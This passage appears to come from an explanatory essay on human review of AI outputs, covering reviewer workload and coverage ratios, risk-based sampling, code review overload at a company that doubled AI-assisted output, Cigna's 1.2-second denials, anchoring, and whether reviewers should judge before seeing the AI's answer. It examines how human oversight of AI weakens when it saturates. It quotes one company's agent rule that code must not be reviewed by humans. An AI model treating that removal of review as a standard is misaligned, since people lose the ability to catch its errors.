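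Time spent is also an ambiguous sign of care. In the medical diagnosis task of *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people decided faster once they had AI support. In the low-stakes group, those who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong, but less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right. In the high-stakes group, there was almost no link between time and correctly resisting the AI. Participants chose how long to take, so the results don't show what would happen if an office gave everyone more time.

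*Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance "robust", which overstates these mixed results. Its experiment was meant to validate a new measure of reliance. It gave 20 people one hour and another 20 people four hours for coding tasks with AI tools, and the measure would pass if it came out higher in the one-hour group. That design assumes that time pressure increases reliance, so it is weak as independent evidence for the effect.

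A second task should have much the same effect as a time limit, since it takes attention away from checking. The joystick in the 1999 flight simulator is the best-known example, but every student had to use it, so the experiment cannot show how much it added to their errors. All of these experiments also leave out the main feature of a real caseload, because no unread cases are waiting when a participant's ten seconds run out. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pressure in clinics typically comes from the volume of cases, not from a countdown.

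### Working out capacity

An office can work out how many cases a reviewer can handle with one division:

capacity = review minutes available ÷ minutes a competent check needs

If telephone calls and meetings take an hour of the housing officer's seven-hour day, she has 360 minutes for claims. At fifteen minutes each, she can review 24 of the 40 claims the office assigns her. Naito writes this constraint as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time each one needs and *C* is the reviewer time available. The officer's coverage ratio, *C* ÷ (*V* × *L*), is 360 ÷ (40 × 15), or 0.6.

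When the ratio is below one, either some claims wait or each gets less time. If the officer keeps to fifteen minutes per claim and 40 arrive each day, 16 a day go unread, and after four weeks 320 are waiting, more than thirteen days' work. Few managers will accept that backlog. If she must clear whatever arrives, her time per claim becomes 360 minutes divided by the day's arrivals, which is nine minutes at 40 claims and four and a half at 80. Four and a half minutes can then become the standard without anyone deciding that it is enough.

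The office should measure how many minutes a competent check needs. It can get this figure from the unaided baseline if it records how long reviewers took as well as what they decided. The figure must also include time for disagreement. If the officer disputes 14 percent of claims and each dispute takes a further twenty minutes, the average time per claim rises from 15 minutes to 17.8 and her capacity falls from 24 claims to 20, so planning for 24 leaves her no time for disputes.

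Planning in minutes is safer than planning in cases, because two cases of the same type can take very different amounts of work. Naito compares a patent application with three claims and ten pages to one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Both count as one application. At the housing desk, a student with one payslip and a self-employed driver with three years of accounts each count as one claim.

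### 400 minutes for 400 outputs

When there is too little time for everything, an office has to choose between a short look at every output and a longer look at some of them. Suppose that a reviewer has 400 minutes for 400 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and that her catch rate after *t* minutes on an output is

0.9 × (1 − *e*^(−*t*/4))

The reviewer catches 20 percent of errors when she spends one minute on a case, 57 percent when she spends four and 78 percent when she spends eight. She never catches more than 90 percent, however long she looks, because some errors leave no trace in the file. The office also has a way to rank the outputs by risk.

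| Plan | Minutes each | Errors among reviewed outputs | Errors caught | Errors missed in review | Errors nobody looked at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 1 | 20 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Riskiest 100 | 4 | 12 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 8 |
| Riskiest 50 | 8 | 8 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 12 |
| Random 100 | 4 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 15 |

Reviewing the riskiest 100 outputs catches 70 percent more errors than glancing at everything. The gain comes entirely from the ranking, since spending the same time on a random 100 catches fewer errors than the glance. Under this formula the first minute on any output is the most productive, so a reviewer who doesn't know where the errors are should spend a minute each on as many outputs as she can. A selection of 100 has to contain more than seven errors to beat the one-minute glance, and a random selection would contain five on average. Narrowing to the riskiest 50 catches slightly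 fewer errors than reviewing the riskiest 100, because the extra minutes on each output don't make up for the four errors left out. Spending five and a half minutes on each of the riskiest 50 and two and a half on each of the next 50 does slightly better than either, catching about 7.1 errors.

These results depend on the shape of the curve. If the first minute is spent opening the file and finding the right page, a one-minute review catches nothing. Reviewing a random 100 cases would then catch 2.4 errors, reviewing the riskiest 100 would catch 5.7, and reviewing the riskiest 50 would catch 5.9. An office whose files are slow to open therefore has more reason to review fewer of them, and good reason to make them faster to open.

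Even the best of these plans lets about 13 of the 20 errors through. When reviewers check only the riskiest 100 outputs, eight of those errors are in outputs that no person has examined. A named manager has to take responsibility for letting the unreviewed outputs take effect, and needs a budget to look for errors among them and correct them. The one-minute plan lets 16 errors through, though it may look more responsible because a named reviewer has approved every output.

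### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies have run into this problem on a large scale. Their programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before they join the main code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

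Total volume grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines. If the median is a fair guide, each reviewer had more than three times as many lines to read.

The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. Since the total had tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Reviews with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent of pull requests, while approvals without a comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before, so most of the extra load went into the quickest response available. Reviewers with twice the load are unlikely to have read everything as carefully as before, though a silent approval can follow a careful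 reading, and He and colleagues could not see how long anyone spent.

Automated reviewers filled much of the gap as their coverage rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company's headline figure, merged pull requests per engineer, did not reflect these changes.

The harm is harder to find. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after an AI-authored change than to open a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such signals miss defects that take longer to appear and that the company may have labelled safer changes as AI-authored. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer did, or people may never have caught many serious errors, so the company lost little when they stopped reading. The company cannot tell which, because it has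 no measured catch rate from before the mandate. Reviewers also did not approve AI-authored changes without scrutiny. These changes drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

This was one company, with unlimited AI budgets and unusual enthusiasm for AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a wider sample of open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that had no trace of AI, and that rate held steady. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. Among people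 who run fleets of AI agents, the rate dropped below 30 percent, but it was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before they had the agents, so the agents don't explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

Reviewers say they are overloaded. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews with 24 developers who all had heavy review loads, reports fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents reported a growing volume of pull requests and low-effort AI submissions from newcomers. Neither study measured how many errors got through.

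### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were signing off denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A system called PxDx compares each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis, and flags mismatches. Most people wouldn't now call this simple lookup AI, but the doctor who signs is in the same position as the benefits officer. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, including 121,000 by one doctor, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

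At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials come to 100 hours of work. A later article by the two outlets, republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, reports that Cigna's dashboards listed a "handle time" of four minutes for prior authorisations, in which a doctor decides in advance whether Cigna will pay for a treatment. Some medical directors complained that they could not do a good job in that time. At that rate, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for sixty doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told the reporters that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

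Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. Patients have since sued. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) repeats the 1.2-second figure only as the plaintiffs' allegation and accepts Cigna's evidence that three of the six named plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx. Courthouse News reported that the judge let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed for at least some of the others, given Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. In its reply to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that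 at the end of October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of three million people. The 1.2-second figure rests on internal records that reporters saw and on former employees' accounts of the practice, and no court had yet ruled on whether it is right.

If the average is even roughly correct, nobody was reading files. If a doctor adds nothing to a check for mismatched codes, the company should say that a computer made the decision and leave the doctor's signature off the letter. Medicare and Medicaid automatically block wrongly coded claims, but they do not automatically refuse payment on medical grounds.

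The case also shows that when an organisation makes nobody responsible for unreviewed errors, its customers can bear the cost. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Those who didn't appeal a wrongful denial paid the bill themselves.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to cap each reviewer's workload. If the housing office gives its officer 20 claims a day, she has enough time to read and sometimes dispute them. But a cap only helps if the office also decides what to do with the other 20 that arrive each day, because a tenant whose rent support comes two months late may be as badly off as one whose claim the office wrongly refuses. Even with enough time, an officer who saw the software's figure first may stay anchored to it for the full eighteen minutes, and how long she can concentrate depends partly on her shifts and breaks.

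Risk-based selection makes better use of the same review time and gives the reviewer more reason to look. In the 400-output example, she catches an error every 15 outputs when she reviews the riskiest 100, compared with one in every 100 when she glances at all of them. But if the ranking comes from the AI's own confidence, the outputs on which the AI is confidently wrong will rank at the bottom and go unreviewed. Some of the developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* already use AI to decide which changes deserve their attention, which raises the same worry if the models share blind spots. A ranking built on visible features of the case, such as self-employment or a recent change of address, avoids that problem but can direct most of the scrutiny at particular groups of people.

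An office can test whether its ranking works by checking a random sample of the outputs ranked too low for review. Suppose the reviewer spends 80 of her 400 minutes on ten outputs picked at random from the 300 she would otherwise skip. She then has 3.2 minutes for each of the riskiest 100 and catches about six errors there instead of 6.8. The sample will contain an error only about one day in four, but after twenty days she will have checked 200 skipped outputs and found about four errors. That is enough to show that the skipped outputs contain errors, although the estimate of the error rate will be rough. Sampling doesn't help the people whose cases it misses, and it can't replace full review where a rule requires a person to decide every case.

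Hiring is the remedy that reviewers themselves would probably choose, and it can be expensive. To catch 16 of the 20 errors, somebody has to spend almost nine minutes on every output, which takes nearly nine reviewers instead of one. Naito adds that hiring only delays the overload if the load keeps compounding. With a fixed staff and a load that grows by a rate *g* each year, multiplying capacity by *k* buys

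ln(*k*) ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years

If the load grows 30 percent a year, doubling the staff delays the point at which reviewers fall behind by 2.6 years, and even a one-off cut of 95 percent in the load delays it by only 11.4. Halving the growth rate to 15 percent nearly doubles the time left before that point. The mathematics is right, but 30 percent a year for a decade is an assumption, and Naito says that the model has not been calibrated. The model also covers only places where anyone can submit as much as they like, which excludes a hospital with a fixed staff. A housing office that serves a limited number of tenants is closer to the hospital, so ordinary staffing may well keep up there.

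AI can also review AI outputs, as at He and colleagues' company. This costs little and scales with the volume. Naito objects that someone has to verify the checker, and that a person who relies on an unverified checker to approve outputs is certifying something nobody has reviewed. The objection is strongest when both systems come from similar models and are likely to miss the same errors. An office could measure how often they do by testing both on cases whose answers it already knows. Some companies openly do without human review, which at least makes it clear that no person has checked the outputs. *Level Up!* quotes the agent instructions at the software company StrongDM, which include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

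Naito proposes limiting what enters the queue. His scheme scores each submission by features that a computer can count, such as pages, claims and references, and caps the total score admitted for review. Anyone who wants to exceed the cap has to wait, and the wait is tied to their identity so that they cannot avoid it by using another name. Nobody judges the content at this stage, because a person doing so would use up the review time that the cap is meant to protect, and an AI might get it wrong. Institutions have begun to ration in simpler ways. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month. Rising volume is putting pressure on institutions. Applications to the Japan Patent Office, for example, reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

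In Naito's simulations, his scheme delays the overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone, but that advantage disappears in most of the simulations if the deterrent wears off within about six years. The parameters are assumptions, so the three years should not be taken as a forecast. The scheme also burdens honest people with complicated cases, because counting pages does not distinguish their applications from padded ones. A limit on how many people may apply for a public benefit would be indefensible.

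An organisation that runs its own AI can take the easier option of slowing it down. A software company, for example, can limit how many unreviewed changes its agents have open at once. He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as authoring capacity, setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. This is more urgent with systems of many agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the failures to guard against. An organisation that uses more accurate software to process more cases still needs a limit, because the total number of errors can rise. Three thousand claims with a 2 percent error rate contain 60 errors, while one thousand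 with a 5 percent error rate contain 50.

The housing office could let its software propose only as many refusals each day as the officers have time to read, and pay the remaining claims provisionally until an officer reviews them. Some of that money would go to people not entitled to it, and the office would have to decide whether to ask for it back.

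## Deciding when the reviewer sees the AI's answer

Even an officer with plenty of time to review a claim can spend all of it reasoning from the software's figure. The office can show her that figure before she opens the file, after she has recorded a verdict, only when she asks for it, or never. Changing when it appears may take only a small edit to the screen. The best choice depends partly on why seeing a figure first affects people, which psychologists have disagreed about since the 1970s.

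### Why a first answer pulls

*The Anchoring Effect in Study Time Allocation* summarises the procedure of an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. A wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65, and participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. They then gave their own estimate. Participants who had seen 65 gave much higher estimates than those who had seen 10, although the number was unrelated to the question.

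The effect is hard to get rid of. According to *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*, it persists even when experimenters tell people to disregard the number. Teovanović (2019), in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, found that overall, people's susceptibility had little to do with their intelligence, reflectiveness or personality. So neither a line of text telling the housing officer to make up her own mind nor recruiting more intelligent officers is likely to help much.

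Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a figure that seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so they usually stop too early. An officer who sees 410 works upwards through the payslips, reaches 450, decides it could be right and closes the file.

The main rival is the selective accessibility account, which *Anchoring Revisited* treats as the accepted explanation. In its example, people judge whether Germany's annual mean temperature is above or below 20°C. They first test whether the answer is 20°C, and they tend to do this by looking for things that fit. Warm afternoons then come to mind more easily than frosts, and their estimate rises. An officer who thinks this way may read the whole file, but she mostly notices the papers that support 410.

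Experiments have not settled which account is right. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* notes that people with depleted mental resources adjust less, which fits the first account, but some studies have found no sign of adjustment in the standard experiment. The second account does not easily explain the results of *Perceptual anchoring effects*, in which anchors swayed people's judgments of proportions they could see in front of them, with no examples to recall. Radiologists and other image reviewers are in much the same position. Both processes may well operate, to different degrees in different tasks.

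If reviewers stop adjusting from the AI's answer too early, an office can leave the answer on the screen and give them more time, fewer interruptions or a better reason to keep going. If they instead collect evidence that fits the AI's answer, more time may only lead them to a better-supported wrong answer. The office then has to hide the AI's answer until they have formed their own view, or make them look for evidence against it. Hiding the answer at first should help in both cases, because reviewers then have nothing to adjust from or confirm.

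*Anchoring Revisited* also describes a more charitable explanation, which is that people assume whoever gives them a number means to be helpful and has picked a plausible one. That assumption is mistaken when the number comes from a wheel of fortune, but sensible when it comes from software that is right on 95 percent of claims. An experiment therefore demonstrates bias only if people move too far towards the AI's answer, or move towards it despite good evidence to the contrary.

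### More time with the answer on screen

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, wrote down what moving too far would mean. In their model, a person choosing between verdicts combines the evidence in the case, the AI's answer and her prior expectation:

P(verdict | evidence, AI's answer) ∝ P(evidence | verdict)^α × P(AI's answer | verdict)^β × P(verdict)^γ

For a rational person all three exponents equal 1. For an anchored person β is above 1, so the AI's answer counts for more than it should. Suppose the housing officer has no prior leaning and the documents favour paying a claim by 30 to 1. The software recommends refusal, and because it is right 95 percent of the time, its recommendation favours refusal by 19 to 1. If β is 1, the combined odds are 30 to 19 for paying, but if β is 1.5, the 19 becomes 83 and she refuses the claim.

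Rastogi and colleagues tested whether more time would reduce anchoring by asking 47 people recruited online to predict whether students would pass a course. Participants saw ten facts about each student and a prediction from an AI that the researchers described as 85 percent accurate. In eight of the 36 test cases, the researchers had reversed the AI's correct prediction, choosing cases that participants should have learned to judge for themselves. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case and could not move on early.

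Participants disagreed with 48 percent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25 seconds. The trend was only just statistically significant. On the other 28 cases, participants disagreed with the AI about 10 percent of the time regardless of how much time they had, although it was wrong on a quarter of them. The extra time seems to have helped people use what they knew, but it did not help with errors they could not recognise.

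A second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. This time participants could see three useful facts that the AI lacked. One group worked without the AI and had 25 seconds for every case. Another saw the AI's predictions and had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. On the low-confidence cases that the AI got wrong, both groups had 25 seconds, but people working alone were right 61.8 percent of the time and people who saw the AI's answer were right 37.5 percent of the time. Groups that averaged 17.5 seconds scored about 36 percent on those cases, so the extra time barely improved accuracy.

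Another group had the 10-second and 25-second timings, also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high", and scored 43.8 percent. No group saw the confidence label without the timings, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Over all cases, whether the AI was right or wrong, every group scored between 61 and 62 percent, including the people who had no AI.

The participants were lay people doing an unfamiliar task for a small bonus, but the comparison is unusually clean. Seeing the AI's answer lowered their accuracy by about 24 points on cases where they knew better than the AI, and the best remedy recovered less than a third of that loss. An office that keeps the AI's answer at the top of the page and gives reviewers more time per case probably won't gain much from the extra time alone.

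### Specialists who see a wrong answer first

In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), wrong AI suggestions cut the accuracy of even moderately experienced radiologists from 81.3 to 24.8 percent, Sánchez reports. That is barely above the figure given earlier for inexperienced radiologists. The study compared each of its 27 radiologists with themselves, so differences between people do not explain the fall. But no group judged the mammograms before seeing the suggestion, so the result cannot show how much a different order would have helped.

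In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, 214 university teachers marked the same course paper. Before reading it, each teacher saw a report from an invented AI detector. When the report highlighted none of the text, teachers who saw an "AI content" of 7 percent gave the paper an average of 73 out of 100, and those who saw 87 percent gave it an average of 61.

Some of that gap is defensible, since a teacher who believes a machine wrote the paper has reason to mark it down for originality. But ratings of the paper's logical structure were also lower with the high score, at 3.5 compared with 4.5 on a seven-point scale, even though machine authorship doesn't make an argument less orderly. No group marked the paper without a report, so it is unclear how much the 87 lowered marks and how much the 7 raised them. The experiment also used only one paper and two extreme detector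 scores.

In both of those studies, people had one chance at each case. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked whether physicians would find out that an AI was wrong if they could see the results of their decisions. In their first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless, because in both groups 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it.

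The physicians treated 89 percent of the patients in the "high" group and 56 percent of those in the "low" group. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians still rated the drug at 67.6 for the "high" patients and 47.2 for the "low" ones.

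The label affected the evidence that the physicians gathered as well as how they read it. In the first experiment, the recovery rates were the same for both labels, but the average physician gave the drug to fewer "low" patients, so she saw only about 12 of them recover after taking it, compared with about 19 "high" patients. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the label may have been reasonable for people who knew nothing about the disease, and they had no comparison group without labels. Following the label is easier to justify for the early patients than for ratings given after 60 results.

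A benefits officer has less chance to learn than these physicians did. If she confirms a wrong refusal, she hears about it only when the tenant appeals. If few tenants appeal, she will conclude from experience that the software is nearly always right.

### Drafts and pre-filled labels

Many reviewers receive a finished letter, a completed form or a set of labels to edit, rather than a bare verdict. When the housing software drafts a refusal letter, it supplies the figure, the reasons and their order, so an officer who disagrees has to rewrite a page instead of pressing a different button. She may also miss what the draft leaves out, because nothing on the page shows that it is missing.

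Sánchez describes an assessment in which clinical experts judged summaries of 184 diseases that GPT-4 wrote for teaching. They rated 56 percent sufficient, 28 percent partially deficient and 16 percent inadequate. An editor will probably throw out the inadequate summaries, but the partially deficient ones are more dangerous because most of their content is right and well put. Drafts may also change what the editor thinks. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and others, which found that co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views.

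Annotators, who label data for training AI models, can work in the same way, correcting labels that a model proposes. When they anchor on those labels, some of the model's errors stay in the training data. For example, a model might sort 1,000 messages into abusive and harmless and get 100 wrong. If annotators who see its labels correct 40 of those errors and change nothing else, the finished set contains 60 errors, all from the model. The next model trained on that set learns the same mistakes, which now appear to have been approved by people.

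The damage is worse if the team also uses those labels to test the model. The model will match 960 of the 1,000 labels and appear to be 96 percent accurate, when its true accuracy is 90 percent. Suppose instead that the annotators label the messages from scratch and make 60 errors unrelated to the model's. Their labels are no more accurate than the first set, but the model now matches only 852 of them. The test understates the model's accuracy but still exposes nearly all of its mistakes.

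A team that can't label everything from scratch should at least label the test set that way. It can also leave a random share of the training items blank and compare the labels people give them with those on the pre-filled items. In a form, the safest fields to pre-fill are those a person can check at a glance, such as a name or date. The officer can work out contested fields, such as countable income, before seeing the software's figure.

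### Four orders for the same claim

In the example claim, the software proposes 410 a month and the documents support 600. With the AI first, the officer sees 410, reads the file and decides on a figure. In judge-first order, she reads the file, records 600, sees 410, then keeps or changes her figure. With AI on request, she reads the file and sees 410 only if she asks. In blind double review, she records 600 without ever seeing the software's figure, and the claim goes to a second officer because the two figures differ.

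| Order | When the AI's answer can pull the reviewer | What the record shows about her independence |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | From the start | Almost nothing, as she has no first verdict |
| Judge-first | When she decides whether to revise | Her first verdict and every change |
| AI on request | From the moment she asks | When she asked, if the system logs it |
| Blind double review | Never | Her unaided verdict on every case |

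Showing the AI's answer only on request is a compromise whose value depends on when reviewers ask. An officer who asks before reading the claim is back to seeing the AI's answer first. One who asks only when she is unsure sees the answer on the claims where she is least able to judge it, and never on those where she is confident but wrong. The 44 physicians with training in AI literacy could choose when to consult their language model, and wrong advice still misled them, so being free not to ask did not protect them enough.

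Blind double review prevents the AI's answer from influencing the first reviewer, but the first reviewer's answer can still anchor the second. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A second officer who sees a colleague's figure of 600 may be as anchored as if the software had supplied it, so she should judge the claim before seeing either figure. The scheme also needs a second person for every disagreement, which not every office has.

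Judge-first order needs only one person, and that person has to settle her own disagreements with the software. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, she is right on 45 of the 140 disagreements and the software on 95, and on five more claims both are wrong. If she keeps her first verdict on a share *r* of the 45 and a share *w* of the 95, the number of errors is

5 + 45 × (1 − *r*) + 95 × *w*

The software alone makes 50 errors. To beat it, the officer must be more than twice as likely to stand by her verdict when it is right as when it is wrong, which is demanding. If she kept 72 percent of her right verdicts and 70 percent of her wrong ones, as Schemmer and colleagues' participants did, 84 errors would remain. Recording her first verdict prevents the software from influencing it, but gives her no way to tell whether she or the software is right.

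### The case for judging first

There are good arguments for judge-first order. A reviewer who must commit to a verdict before seeing the AI's answer has to read the file, look for evidence and form her own view, which the AI's answer should then update instead of replacing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) supports the idea with experimental evidence that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. Judging first also keeps the reviewer in practice and gives the office the first verdicts it needs to measure reliance.

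In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers worked in this order. They first judged whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Over the whole sequence, average accuracy rose from 49.2 to 62.6 percent on those 12 and fell from 62.3 to 57.5 percent on the others.

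The fall of about five points is much smaller than the mammogram readers' losses of 37 to 60 points, but the order may not explain the difference, because the tasks, readers and images also differed. Rainey and colleagues did not report the fall as significant. They also scored first verdicts image by image and final verdicts by whole examination, so some of the change may come from having seen all the views. Students said the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds in 33 percent of cases, compared with 19 percent for qualified radiographers. Testing the effect of the order would require randomly assigning people to one order or the other.

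### The heart-sound trial

Schlicker and colleagues did that in a preregistered trial with 48 participants. Of these participants, whom they call physicians, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors working under supervision and 11 were experienced. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation just before each recording. The other half listened, gave a verdict and a confidence rating, saw the recommendation, listened again if they wished, and gave a final verdict.

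The researchers told all the participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. They then lowered its accuracy in stages, from 90 percent on the first ten sounds to 60 percent on the next ten, 50 percent on the third ten and zero on the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

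Over the four blocks, assisted accuracy fell from 81 to 58 percent. The two groups hardly differed over all 40 sounds, although the researchers had expected the judge-first group to resist the failing AI better. In the last block, the AI was wrong on every sound, so a correct answer meant catching its error. Participants who saw the AI's answer first did this 65 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the judge-first group.

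The judge-first participants' first verdicts were about as accurate at the end of the trial as at the beginning. From the second block onwards, their assisted answers were less accurate than those first verdicts, which means they abandoned some correct verdicts after seeing the AI's answer.

The trial gives good reason to doubt that judging first protects people when an AI fails, but only weak evidence that it harms them. Performance over the four blocks differed between the groups by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.037), but the main paper does not test the last block separately. A rough calculation from the paper's averages and standard deviations puts the gap in that block at 12.5 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −2 to 27. The groups were close overall, so the judge-first participants probably did slightly better in the earlier blocks.

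### Why a first verdict did not hold

Schlicker and colleagues offer a tentative explanation based on confidence. As the AI got worse, the judge-first participants became less sure of their own first verdicts, although these were as accurate as before, and their trust in the AI declined only later. They seem to have taken the growing number of disagreements with the AI as evidence that they were wrong themselves. Only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and even when the researchers asked directly, only 18 said they had noticed.

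Given what the researchers had told them, the participants were not being foolish. Consider a listener who is right three times in four and believes that the AI is right 96 percent of the time. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, the odds that the AI is the one in the right are

(0.96 × 0.25) ÷ (0.04 × 0.75) = 8

She should switch. But if the AI is right only half the time, the same calculation gives odds of 1 to 3, and she should keep her own answer. Her mistake is overestimating the AI's accuracy, and changing when she sees its answer does not correct that. Judging first does let her count how often she and the AI disagree, and she could have used that count to notice her mistake, but the procedure did not include telling her who had been right.

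Selective accessibility may also have played a part, though nobody tested this in the trial. The participants could replay the recording after seeing the AI's answer. Someone who has just read "abnormal" will listen for a murmur, and in a noisy recording she may think she hears one. If so, her second listening is an AI-first judgment, even though she has already made an independent one.

The trial has other limits. Its blocks always came in the same sequence, so tiredness or practice could have contributed to the pattern. The mismatched pictures appeared at the same time as the AI's complete failure, so it is impossible to separate their effects. Participants saw no patient and had no other clinical information. A fall in AI accuracy from 90 percent to zero within 40 cases would also be unusual in practice, and an office would hope to detect such a failure by other means. In the first block,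 which is the most realistic, participants were 81 percent accurate with both orders combined, while the AI was 90 percent accurate.

For an office, judge-first order therefore works better as a measurement than as a safeguard. It requires a full reading of each case, but the office can limit it to a sample. If the software hides its answer on a random tenth of claims until the officer has recorded a verdict, the office gets unaided verdicts on those claims for a tenth of the extra work. The office can also use the sample to check whether the officer is disagreeing with the software more often over time, which the heart-sound participants failed to notice in themselves.

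Where errors are serious enough to justify having reviewers judge every case before they see the software's answer, the office should give them an up-to-date figure for how often the software has recently been wrong on the office's own cases. When a reviewer and the software disagree, someone else should make the final decision if the office has the staff. An office with only one reviewer might ask her to write a sentence naming the evidence that changed her mind whenever she abandons her own verdict. Most offices ask for a justification only when she rejects the software's answer. Requiring an explanation for changed verdicts would need its own trial, because she should change her verdict in most disagreements with good software, and the extra sentence might make her reluctant to do so.

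### Whether explanations help or persuade

Developers often add an explanation to the AI's answer so that the reviewer can check the reasoning, but the explanation may only make the answer more convincing. Rastogi and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and others (2021) in which explanations supporting the AI's decision tended to worsen overreliance. Selective accessibility would predict this, because an explanation gives the reviewer ready-made evidence that fits the answer.

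In the essay-marking experiment, half of the teachers received a detector report that showed four sentences of the student's paper in red, with a note about reviewing them. The sentences were formulaic but contained no obvious errors. When the detector score was 7 percent, the highlighting made no significant difference to the mark. When the score was 87 percent, teachers who saw the highlighting gave an average mark of 52, compared with 61 from those who saw the same sentences in black. It seems that the high score made teachers suspicious and they took the highlighted sentences as confirmation.

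The heatmaps in the radiographer study did a different kind of harm. On examinations that contained an abnormality, accuracy fell from about 66 to 58 percent after participants saw the heatmap and before they saw any diagnosis, a statistically significant drop. (Another table in the paper gives a smaller drop, from 62.7 to 58.5 percent.) Perhaps the heatmap drew attention away from the fracture. Sánchez notes that such explanations are approximations, computed after the AI has produced its answer. Small changes to the input can alter them, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output.

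Showing the AI's confidence worked better in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, where it accompanied the improvement on cases the AI got wrong with low confidence. It is useful only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The radiographers' AI missed one abnormality with 99.3 percent confidence, and a reviewer who had learned to check high-confidence answers less carefully would have missed it too.

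Explanations are probably more useful when they point the reviewer to something she can check. If the explanation is "Income too high", the housing officer has to trust the software. If it is "Counted payslips of 3 March and 17 March", she can look at both documents and will see if they are the same payslip scanned twice. Sánchez likewise prefers named sources and explicit statements of uncertainty to written justifications.

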